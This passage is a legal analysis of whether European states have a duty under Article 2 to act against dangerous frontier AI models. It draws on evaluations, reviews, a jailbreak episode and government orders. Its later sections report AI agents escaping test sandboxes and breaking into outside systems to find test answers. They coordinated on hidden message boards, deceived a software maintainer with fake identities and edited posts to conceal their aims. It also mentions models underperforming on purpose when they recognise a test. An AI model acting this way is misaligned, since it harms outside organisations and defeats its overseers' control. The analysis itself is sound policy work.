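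Developers differ in how they run those tests and how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares them on details such as the scope of their cyber tests, the tools they gave the model and the baselines they used. These details affect how much a result proves. The result of a controlled trial with a practical task, for example, bears much more directly on the question a court has to answer than a high score on written biology questions.

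A test by a government institute is the best evidence of state knowledge. Britain, which is bound by the Convention, has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the capabilities and safeguards of models released between 2022 and October 2025. If the institute found a grave danger in one model, British ministers could not easily argue that the state had not known, since the institute is part of the state. Officials in other countries, such as Portugal or Poland, would not automatically know, but they would if Britain told them or published the result. If Britain did neither, the question would be whether they should have asked.

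In *Öneryıldız*, the Court inferred knowledge partly from regulations that already dealt with methane. A claimant could argue similarly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists chemical and biological misuse among the risks that developers should assess. That would show that governments knew of the general problem, but not that they knew about a particular model.

Outside replication would make a developer's finding more credible, but published outside checks often consist of reading the developer's argument. *Lessons from External Review* describes how six people, with only limited contact with the company, spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Such a review can expose a gap in the reasoning, but it may not reveal a wrong test result. Finding one requires running tests on the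 model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, covers independent external testing for both biological and cyber risks.

Even a repeated test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does worse. The developer and a government institute could then both get the same falsely reassuring result. Google's report has a section on this possibility in its assessment of biological and related weapons. A state that had checked for this behaviour would have a good defence if the danger came to light later, because the Court tries not to judge states with hindsight.

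The Court has not required replication. It relied on a single, disputed expert report in *Öneryıldız* and on credible but unproven health concerns in *Cannavacciuolo*. By those standards, one competent government test of a named model should establish the state's knowledge of the risk. A developer's announcement without evidence would probably only oblige the state to ask for the evidence.

### What METR's reviews say about a developer's assurance

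Developers also tell governments that their models are safe. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the assessment also covered an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A government that looked only at released products might not have known that this model existed.

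METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during Anthropic's check before publication.

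Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to keep the models' aims acceptable. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

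In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to extensive non-public data. It examined the danger that models might automate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outside review can also lead a developer to correct its report. After an earlier review, published in May (METR, 2026), METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version of its February report.

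A government that had done nothing could cite these reviews in its defence, since competent outsiders agreed that the risk was low. The defence would weaken with each new model, because an assurance based on one model's limited capabilities is weak evidence about a more capable successor. The reviews dealt with misalignment and automated research, so they are not evidence that a model's safeguards against biological misuse work.

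A developer has a financial interest in the outcome of its own safety assessment, unlike the psychiatrist whose opinion helped the London police in *Osman*. Governments have had public notice since October 2026 that the evidence behind one leading developer's assurance looked weaker to reviewers who saw the unpublished parts. A government that could have requested the full evidence but read only the published parts would struggle to explain why.

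### A biological finding one week before release

Suppose a government institute in a Council of Europe state tests a model a week before its planned release. In a controlled trial with the safeguards removed, the model gives novices substantial help towards a biological attack. A second team confirms the result, and the institute tells the minister the same day. The developer intends to release the model on schedule.

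The state clearly knows the result, because its own institute ran the trial, and the result concerns a single product. The government might still doubt how well the trial's harmless task represents a real attack, but it would have to raise that with its own experts quickly.

It is harder to say whether the risk is real, because the trial does not show whether anyone will attempt an attack and succeed. If a court required the "very high degree of risk" that Lord Phillips understood *Osman* to require, the claim would probably fail. It would have a better chance under the lower threshold in *Rabone*, especially if the intelligence services knew of people looking for such a weapon.

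On immediacy, the release is a week away, but any deaths might come months or years later. The comparison with the rubbish tip at Ümraniye is imperfect before release because the public is not yet exposed.

Identifying whose lives are at risk is probably the weakest part of the claim, because an epidemic could reach any resident. The cases about dangerous prisoners on leave support the claim only somewhat, because the state held those prisoners and chose to let them out. Here a private company controls the model, even when the state knows about its capabilities from testing.

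In a week, the government could still show the developer the results, ask for a delay and offer to test a repaired version. It could also warn other governments and alert its police and health services. None of this would be a disproportionate burden. The government might lack the legal power to order a delay, but it would have no excuse for not asking for one.

The state of the safeguards could change these answers considerably. To compare the possibilities, take some invented figures. Five novices a year attempt an attack somewhere in the world, the model's help adds 1 in 1,000 to each one's chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. If everyone gets past the safeguards, the expected number of extra deaths per year is

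5 × 1 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 500.

The table changes only the share of attackers who get past the safeguards.

| Facts at release | Share who get past the safeguards | Expected extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 2% | 10 |
| Safeguards fail | 80% | 400 |
| Weights published | 100% | 500 |

If the institute's specialists try to get past the safeguards and fail, the government could reasonably let the release go ahead and keep testing. It would still need good evidence that the safeguards hold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes tests in which simulated users adapt to the model's answers over a whole conversation, which is a harder test than a fixed dialogue. The government would also have to ask about any version without safeguards, like those that Anthropic and Google gave to trusted partners. Protection would then depend on how carefully the company chooses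 its partners and how well those partners guard their access.

If the specialists do get past the safeguards, the case looks much more like Ümraniye. The state knows of a particular defect and a fairly cheap remedy, and it can check whether the remedy works. At a minimum, the state should ask the developer to delay the release. Because the developer runs the model on its own servers, it could also repair the safeguards after release, but people would be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

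Publishing the weights raises the expected number of extra deaths per year only from 400 to 500, but it has a larger effect on how long the danger lasts. If the developer repairs failed safeguards after a month, the expected number of extra deaths is about 33, and the chance that the model's help has led to a successful attack is about 1 in 3,000. If the weights are published, nobody can repair the copies. Over ten years, if nothing else changes, the expected number of extra deaths rises to 5,000 and the chance of a successful attack to about 1 in 20.

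### Whether an irreversible release makes the risk immediate

A claimant could argue that the risk becomes immediate when the developer is about to publish the weights, even if deaths would come years later. The Osmans lost because they could not identify a decisive stage at which the police should have acted. A release date is such a stage, because the state can deal with one company before publication but faces an unknown number of copies afterwards. If the duty arose only when an attack was near, it would be too late to take the most effective step, which is stopping the release. The Court often says that Convention rights must be practical and effective, and the right to life would have little effect against such a danger if the duty arose that late.

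The climate judgment gives this argument some support, because the Grand Chamber took irreversibility into account when it interpreted "imminent". Everyday ideas of danger support it too. Someone who buries a landmine beside a footpath endangers walkers that day, even if nobody steps on it for years.

A government would reply that a landmine needs only a passer-by to set it off, while a model's capability still needs an attacker, materials and time. Each of these gives the state another chance to prevent deaths. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, police can investigate the buyers, and health services can contain an outbreak. The government would accept that release is the last chance to control the model, but argue that Article 2 concerns lives, which the state can still save afterwards. It could also argue that publishing weights does not inevitably lead to an attack, citing *Brincat*,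 where it counted against the former shipyard workers that asbestos did not inevitably lead to cancer.

The government could also argue that stopping one release achieves little if others will soon offer the same capability. Sioli expected others to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills soon. This argument is strong if the weights of an equally capable model are already public. Otherwise, even a few months' delay could be worthwhile, because the state could use the time to prepare.

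Under current case law, the government has the stronger argument about immediacy. In the climate case, the harm had already begun and scientists understood how it would grow, whereas here nobody knows whether there will ever be an attack. But the later chances to prevent an attack are less reassuring than they sound, since the police would have to find a single attacker among everyone who had downloaded the model. The argument from irreversibility is strongest when the weights are about to be published, the state's own tests confirm the danger and no comparable model is freely available. It is much weaker when the model is on the developer's servers, because the developer can still switch it off.

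The result could be the opposite if the security services knew that a particular group already had the materials and was waiting for the model's weights. The government could then no longer argue that the danger still depended on an attacker and materials, and a court could find the risk immediate on an ordinary reading of *Osman*, without relying on irreversibility.

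## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department sent the company an order that led it to switch the model off worldwide. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

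The European Convention does not bind the United States, so the order raises no question under Article 2. A European claimant would probably still cite it to argue that if the US government could take a model offline over one report of failed safeguards, the British or French government could do the same, and was perhaps required to.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

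The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Export controls mainly restrict what a company may send abroad, but can also cover foreigners who use controlled technology inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

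Anthropic executives then held two weeks of talks with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could limit who used it.

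The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The reported way past the safeguards

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. These details come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended.

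Anthropic conceded that the technique worked. It thinks no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would give users access to a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

The dispute was about what the technique had exposed. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. It believed the researchers had bypassed only these extra refusals and obtained only routine defensive work.

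Anthropic's two accounts differ on one point. On 12 June the company described only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit on 30 June. If every other model could write the same code, the omission matters little when assessing how dangerous Fable 5 was. But it is a reason for a government to obtain the underlying report before relying on a developer's first response.

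Wingrove and Metz wrote on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The main change to Fable 5 was a new classifier, a small automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks and computing power for official testing.

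The failure of the old safeguards had led to the order. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### The arguments for and against the order

US officials gave little public explanation for the order beyond their fear that hostile users could bypass the model's safeguards. Much of the best argument for the order comes from Anthropic's own statements. The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the general public. By the third day after release, officials had a report that outsiders had bypassed the safeguards.

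On that day nobody in government could be sure how much further the technique would reach. Shutting down a service can be reversed within days, unlike an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Bove cites a *Politico* report that officials had already tried a milder step, asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Removing Fable 5 would not hinder an attacker who could get the same help from other models. Anthropic also said that every developer's safeguards have similar gaps, so applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

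The argument about other models is the stronger of the two. A government could avoid halting the whole industry by applying the strict standard only to models with abilities like those of Mythos 5, but it would then need evidence that a jailbreak had exposed those abilities. The Amazon report apparently contained none. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, but outsiders can check its comparison by giving the same task to the other models.

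On the published facts, Anthropic was probably right about the finding. The officials' case was strongest on the first evening, before anyone had made the comparison, and weakened over the following days. The form of the order also suited the danger poorly, since an American citizen can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can. The order removed the danger posed by American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

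### The Osman questions with the same evidence

If Fable 5 had still been running on 12 June, a European government that received the Amazon report that day could have answered the five questions from *Osman* fairly clearly, though not on every point.

To decide whether the risk was real, the government would have to compare Fable 5 with the other models an attacker could use. Take some invented figures. Attackers make 200 serious attempts a year to break into hospital systems, and 5% succeed with the help of models already on the market. If the jailbreak offers only the same help, Fable 5 adds no successful attacks at all. If a wider jailbreak raised the success rate to 8%, the number of extra break-ins per year would be

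200 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 6.

If one in twenty break-ins led to a death, there would be 0.3 extra deaths a year. Anthropic's tests suggest that the Amazon technique belonged to the first case, in which the added risk to life is about zero.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks. Two of its four criteria measure how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker and how many kinds of attack it works for, which a court could use as evidence on whether a risk is real. The other two measure how easily someone could find the technique and how easily they could turn it into a real attack, which a court could use as evidence on whether the risk is immediate. None of the criteria measures who would be hurt, so a jailbreak could score highly on all four even if the potential victims were unknown.

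Immediacy would be the easiest part for a claimant to prove. The model was on sale and the technique worked on it, so the exposure was as continuous as at the rubbish tip in Ümraniye. But continuous exposure only helps the claimant if the jailbreak adds something dangerous. As for whose life was at risk, nothing in Anthropic's accounts connects the vulnerabilities to a hospital, a power grid or any other system on which lives depend.

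Different governments would have known different things. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Britain could rely on those results until it received the Amazon report, and would then have to check whether they still held. A government without such an institute, or without the report, would at least have known about the American order, which was public the same day. Like the US Navy's precautions in *Cannavacciuolo*, the order could count as a warning, but so little detail was available that it would mainly give other governments a reason to ask Washington and Anthropic for the evidence.

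The government could reasonably have had its own experts repeat the test on Fable 5 and on rival models, which should take days rather than months. It could also have pressed Anthropic for a repair and told hospitals and utilities which flaws to fix. A complete shutdown would have been much harder to justify, partly because it creates safety risks of its own. Mythos 5 was meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers did. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing access for its international partners, so a European software supplier that relied on the model would have gone without it for longer.

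A European state with this evidence would therefore have had a duty to investigate promptly, and would have had trouble defending a decision to ignore the report. It probably would not have had a duty to order a halt to Fable 5.

### Facts that would change the answer

A universal jailbreak would matter most to whether the risk was real. If it gave users the full abilities of Mythos 5, and no other available model matched them, the government could no longer say that Fable 5 added nothing to the risk. But the danger would still be spread over everyone who depends on computers, so a jailbreak alone might not be enough under current case law.

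The claim would be much stronger if the flaws were in software that keeps particular patients alive, because those patients would be an identifiable group. But as with the hospital flaw that Gemini 4 Argon found, halting the model would matter mainly if attackers could exploit the flaws faster than hospitals could repair them.

If the state had intelligence that a criminal group was using the jailbreak against hospitals, the case would be close to an ordinary *Osman* situation. The state would know of an attacker, a method and a group of likely victims, and would clearly have to act. The action required would depend partly on what Anthropic could and would do. If the company could block the technique or close the group's accounts the same day, the state could reasonably accept that. A halt might be the only effective step left if the company refused or its repairs kept failing.

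A duty to halt the model would therefore probably arise only if the model added a serious danger, there was some link to people whose lives depend on the systems under attack, and no narrower measure would work in time. The published evidence on Fable 5 establishes none of these conditions.

### A power to halt and a duty to halt

A government can have the legal power to halt a model without having a duty to use it. The events of June 2026 show that the US government had found such a power and was willing to use it. They are not evidence that the US government, or a European one, would have broken the law by leaving the model online.

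A legislature can set a low threshold for a power to intervene, so that officials may act on a suspicion while they gather facts. The threshold for the operational duty is higher, because a state that fails to act once the duty arises has violated someone's right to life. Between the two thresholds, a government may act but does not have to. In Europe, a pause of a few days ordered on the evening of 12 June would probably have fallen in this range, if national law had provided a power to order it.

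A legal power to suspend a model still affects the state's duty to protect life, because under *Osman* authorities only have to take steps within their powers. Once a law lets a minister suspend a model, the state can no longer argue that it had no lawful way to act, and has to explain why the minister left a dangerous model running. Whether European governments already have such a power, through the EU's rules on recalling models or otherwise, is a separate question.

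A claimant could use the American order to show that a state can get a model switched off within hours, which would make it hard for a European government to call the step impossible. But the order is weak evidence that the danger was real, because the US government withdrew it once the company had improved one classifier and promised closer cooperation.

### The request to delay GPT-5.6

During the same weeks, the US government restricted another model without issuing an order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that the administration had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first as a preview for a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access "customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in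 advance. OpenAI had been talking to the White House's cyber and science policy offices before the request, so the concern was probably cybersecurity again.

OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it announced a preview for government-approved partners, with wider access to follow in the coming weeks, according to Wingrove and Metz.

Officials made this request before the public had GPT-5.6, and the reports mention no jailbreak or other specific defect in the model. The request is therefore weaker evidence of a real and immediate risk than the Fable 5 episode. It is more useful on the question of reasonable steps, because the government obtained a delay simply by asking. A staged release also gives testers time while some customers can already use the model.

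A request from a European government would be less certain to work. OpenAI received the US request less than two weeks after Washington had taken a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to think that an order might follow a refusal. Amodei had reportedly refused when officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A smaller state with no power to compel the company might also be refused, but it could then at least show that it had tried.

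### The process Anthropic asked for

On 12 June Anthropic called for a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, one that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By October it was circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill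 would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model.

The government could not have met this test in June on the evidence Anthropic has described. Critics saw this as the problem with the draft bill, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

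The draft would fit Article 2 badly if a European state copied it. Under *Osman* a danger to one person can be enough, but the draft sets the threshold at 50, so a state might owe protection to ten patients on ventilators and have no power to halt the model that endangered them. The state also could not act until a risk was imminent, which would leave almost no room for a precautionary pause. The draft is broader than *Osman* in one respect, because the government would not have to identify the 50 people.

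### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three other proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

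Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version published by Rep. Trahan's office, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Anthropic's draft does. But the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", a phrase that does not mention imminence. A regulator using this definition could examine dangers well before the operational duty would arise under *Osman*.

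The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Its sponsors released an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, which Targeted News Service covered. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

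In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The phrase is close to the "real and immediate risk" of *Osman*, but "serious" suggests how bad the harm would be, whereas "real" appears to concern how likely it is. Jacobs is also describing when officials may act, not when they must. Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the delay. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

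Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials would decide before the public was exposed, so they would no longer have to recall a product from hundreds of millions of users. In Europe, licensing would also make the state more answerable, just as authorising the rubbish tip strengthened the Turkish authorities' duty in *Öneryıldız*. A European government that had licensed a model could not easily argue that the danger came only from a private company.

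## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

The US government took Fable 5 offline because it feared what hostile users might do with it. In 2026 AI agents also broke into outside organisations' computers with no hostile user involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) were training or testing the agents at the time, often with safeguards switched off. The developers and AISI report no deaths from these incidents, whereas in other cases families blame a chatbot for a suicide. A claimant relying on the break-ins under Article 2 would have to show how a break-in at a software company is evidence of a danger to someone's life.

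### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when the company was training several research models by rewarding them for completing tasks. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they began leaving messages for each other there. By late May they had also used it to get onto the internet.

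An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the managers who dealt with a later security alert did not understand its significance. On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, and that day agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

OpenAI was then running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They found Hugging Face passwords and keys exposed on the internet and used them, along with previously unknown flaws in the platform, to run their own code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to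 the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the platform, but went ahead after another posted "GO".

The agents obtained limited private data and credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents also used four accounts on four other online services, including one that relayed their traffic. The break-in did not improve the agents' test scores.

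Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The authorities therefore knew of the attack within about a week, though Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI also has a system that monitors agents' written reasoning and would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been switched on for this test.

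OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and shut down the research model most responsible. It also made that monitoring compulsory when it trains or tests its most capable models with tools. It paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### The Australian Medicare portal

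OpenAI then searched the records of billions of agent runs and found an earlier breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. On 19 June, an agent working on a task about medical spending failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

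OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October it admitted to lawmakers that it had mishandled the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The government set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

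If this had happened in Europe, the state could not easily have known about it before 10 September. A claimant would therefore have to argue, under the framework duty, that the law should have required the developer to report sooner. The EU has its own rules on reporting serious incidents. Because an authority that invites warnings should read them, the state would be in a weaker position once the email reached an official inbox.

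### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports its findings from 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup at an outside testing partner had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model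 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems.

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The report does not mention telling any government. A government that relied on Anthropic's publications would therefore have learned of the April incident after at least three months, and of the January incident after more than seven months.

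In July Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it judged instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

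This revision affects what a state ought to have known. A government that accepted the July account could have thought that correct network settings would solve the problem. By September it would have known that the models' behaviour was also a cause. METR is investigating all four incidents independently.

### The British government's own test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar event in a government test. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

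In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

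The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Because AISI is part of the British state, the state knew as soon as AISI noticed. The state told the public on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI now plans to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run.

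Britain is the only state involved in these incidents that is bound by the Convention and was running the agents itself. It could not have argued that a private company was the source of the danger or that the government lacked the power to stop the agents.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got onto the internet again. It was training with a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this. The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

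OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). In one case they found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. As far as the published accounts show, no government ordered the pause, and President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

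OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with live internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch had failed. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

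### What a break-in without deaths proves

These incidents prove that named systems can act outside the limits their operators set and harm organisations that have never used them, so a government could no longer dismiss that as speculation. But they do not show that the next unauthorised act would threaten anyone's life. The agents were looking for test answers and spending figures, and no one's life depended on the computers they entered. A government could compare the data theft to the attacks on the Osmans' property, which had not threatened life either.

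The test conditions weaken the evidence against products on sale. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the company's first three incidents. A claimant who wanted a government to withdraw a public chatbot would therefore have to show that the danger remains despite those protections.

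A model can harm outsiders whether or not it is on sale. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The incidents are therefore better evidence for supervising how developers train and test models than for recalling their products. European governments have few ways to supervise a laboratory in California, but they can protect their own hospitals and power supplies.

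### Near misses as notice

EU aviation law requires airlines to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, and British employers must report certain dangerous occurrences at work even if nobody was hurt. The same failure can end harmlessly or fatally, depending on luck. In AISI's test, a less careful maintainer might have approved the malicious code, but the agent's behaviour would have been just as bad.

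The Strasbourg case law offers some support for treating near misses the same way. In *Budayeva*, the Court blamed Russia for not preparing after an earlier mudslide. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it hopes to match the rigour of safety arguments in aviation and nuclear power, though it considers this harder for AI.

However, regulators mainly use near misses to decide what to inspect and repair, and do not conclude from each one that someone is about to die. In an aviation near miss, one more error could have killed a plane full of people, but several more things would have had to go wrong for the theft of test data from Hugging Face to kill anyone.

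Anthropic and OpenAI found most of these incidents by searching their own records. If every published incident obliged governments to halt a model, developers would have a reason to search less thoroughly and disclose less. EU aviation law gives people who report their own mistakes some protection from punishment, partly to avoid discouraging such reports.

The better view is that a near miss puts the state on notice that it must investigate. It can also support a complaint that the state's laws and supervision are too weak. A claimant would need more than a near miss to establish a real and immediate risk.

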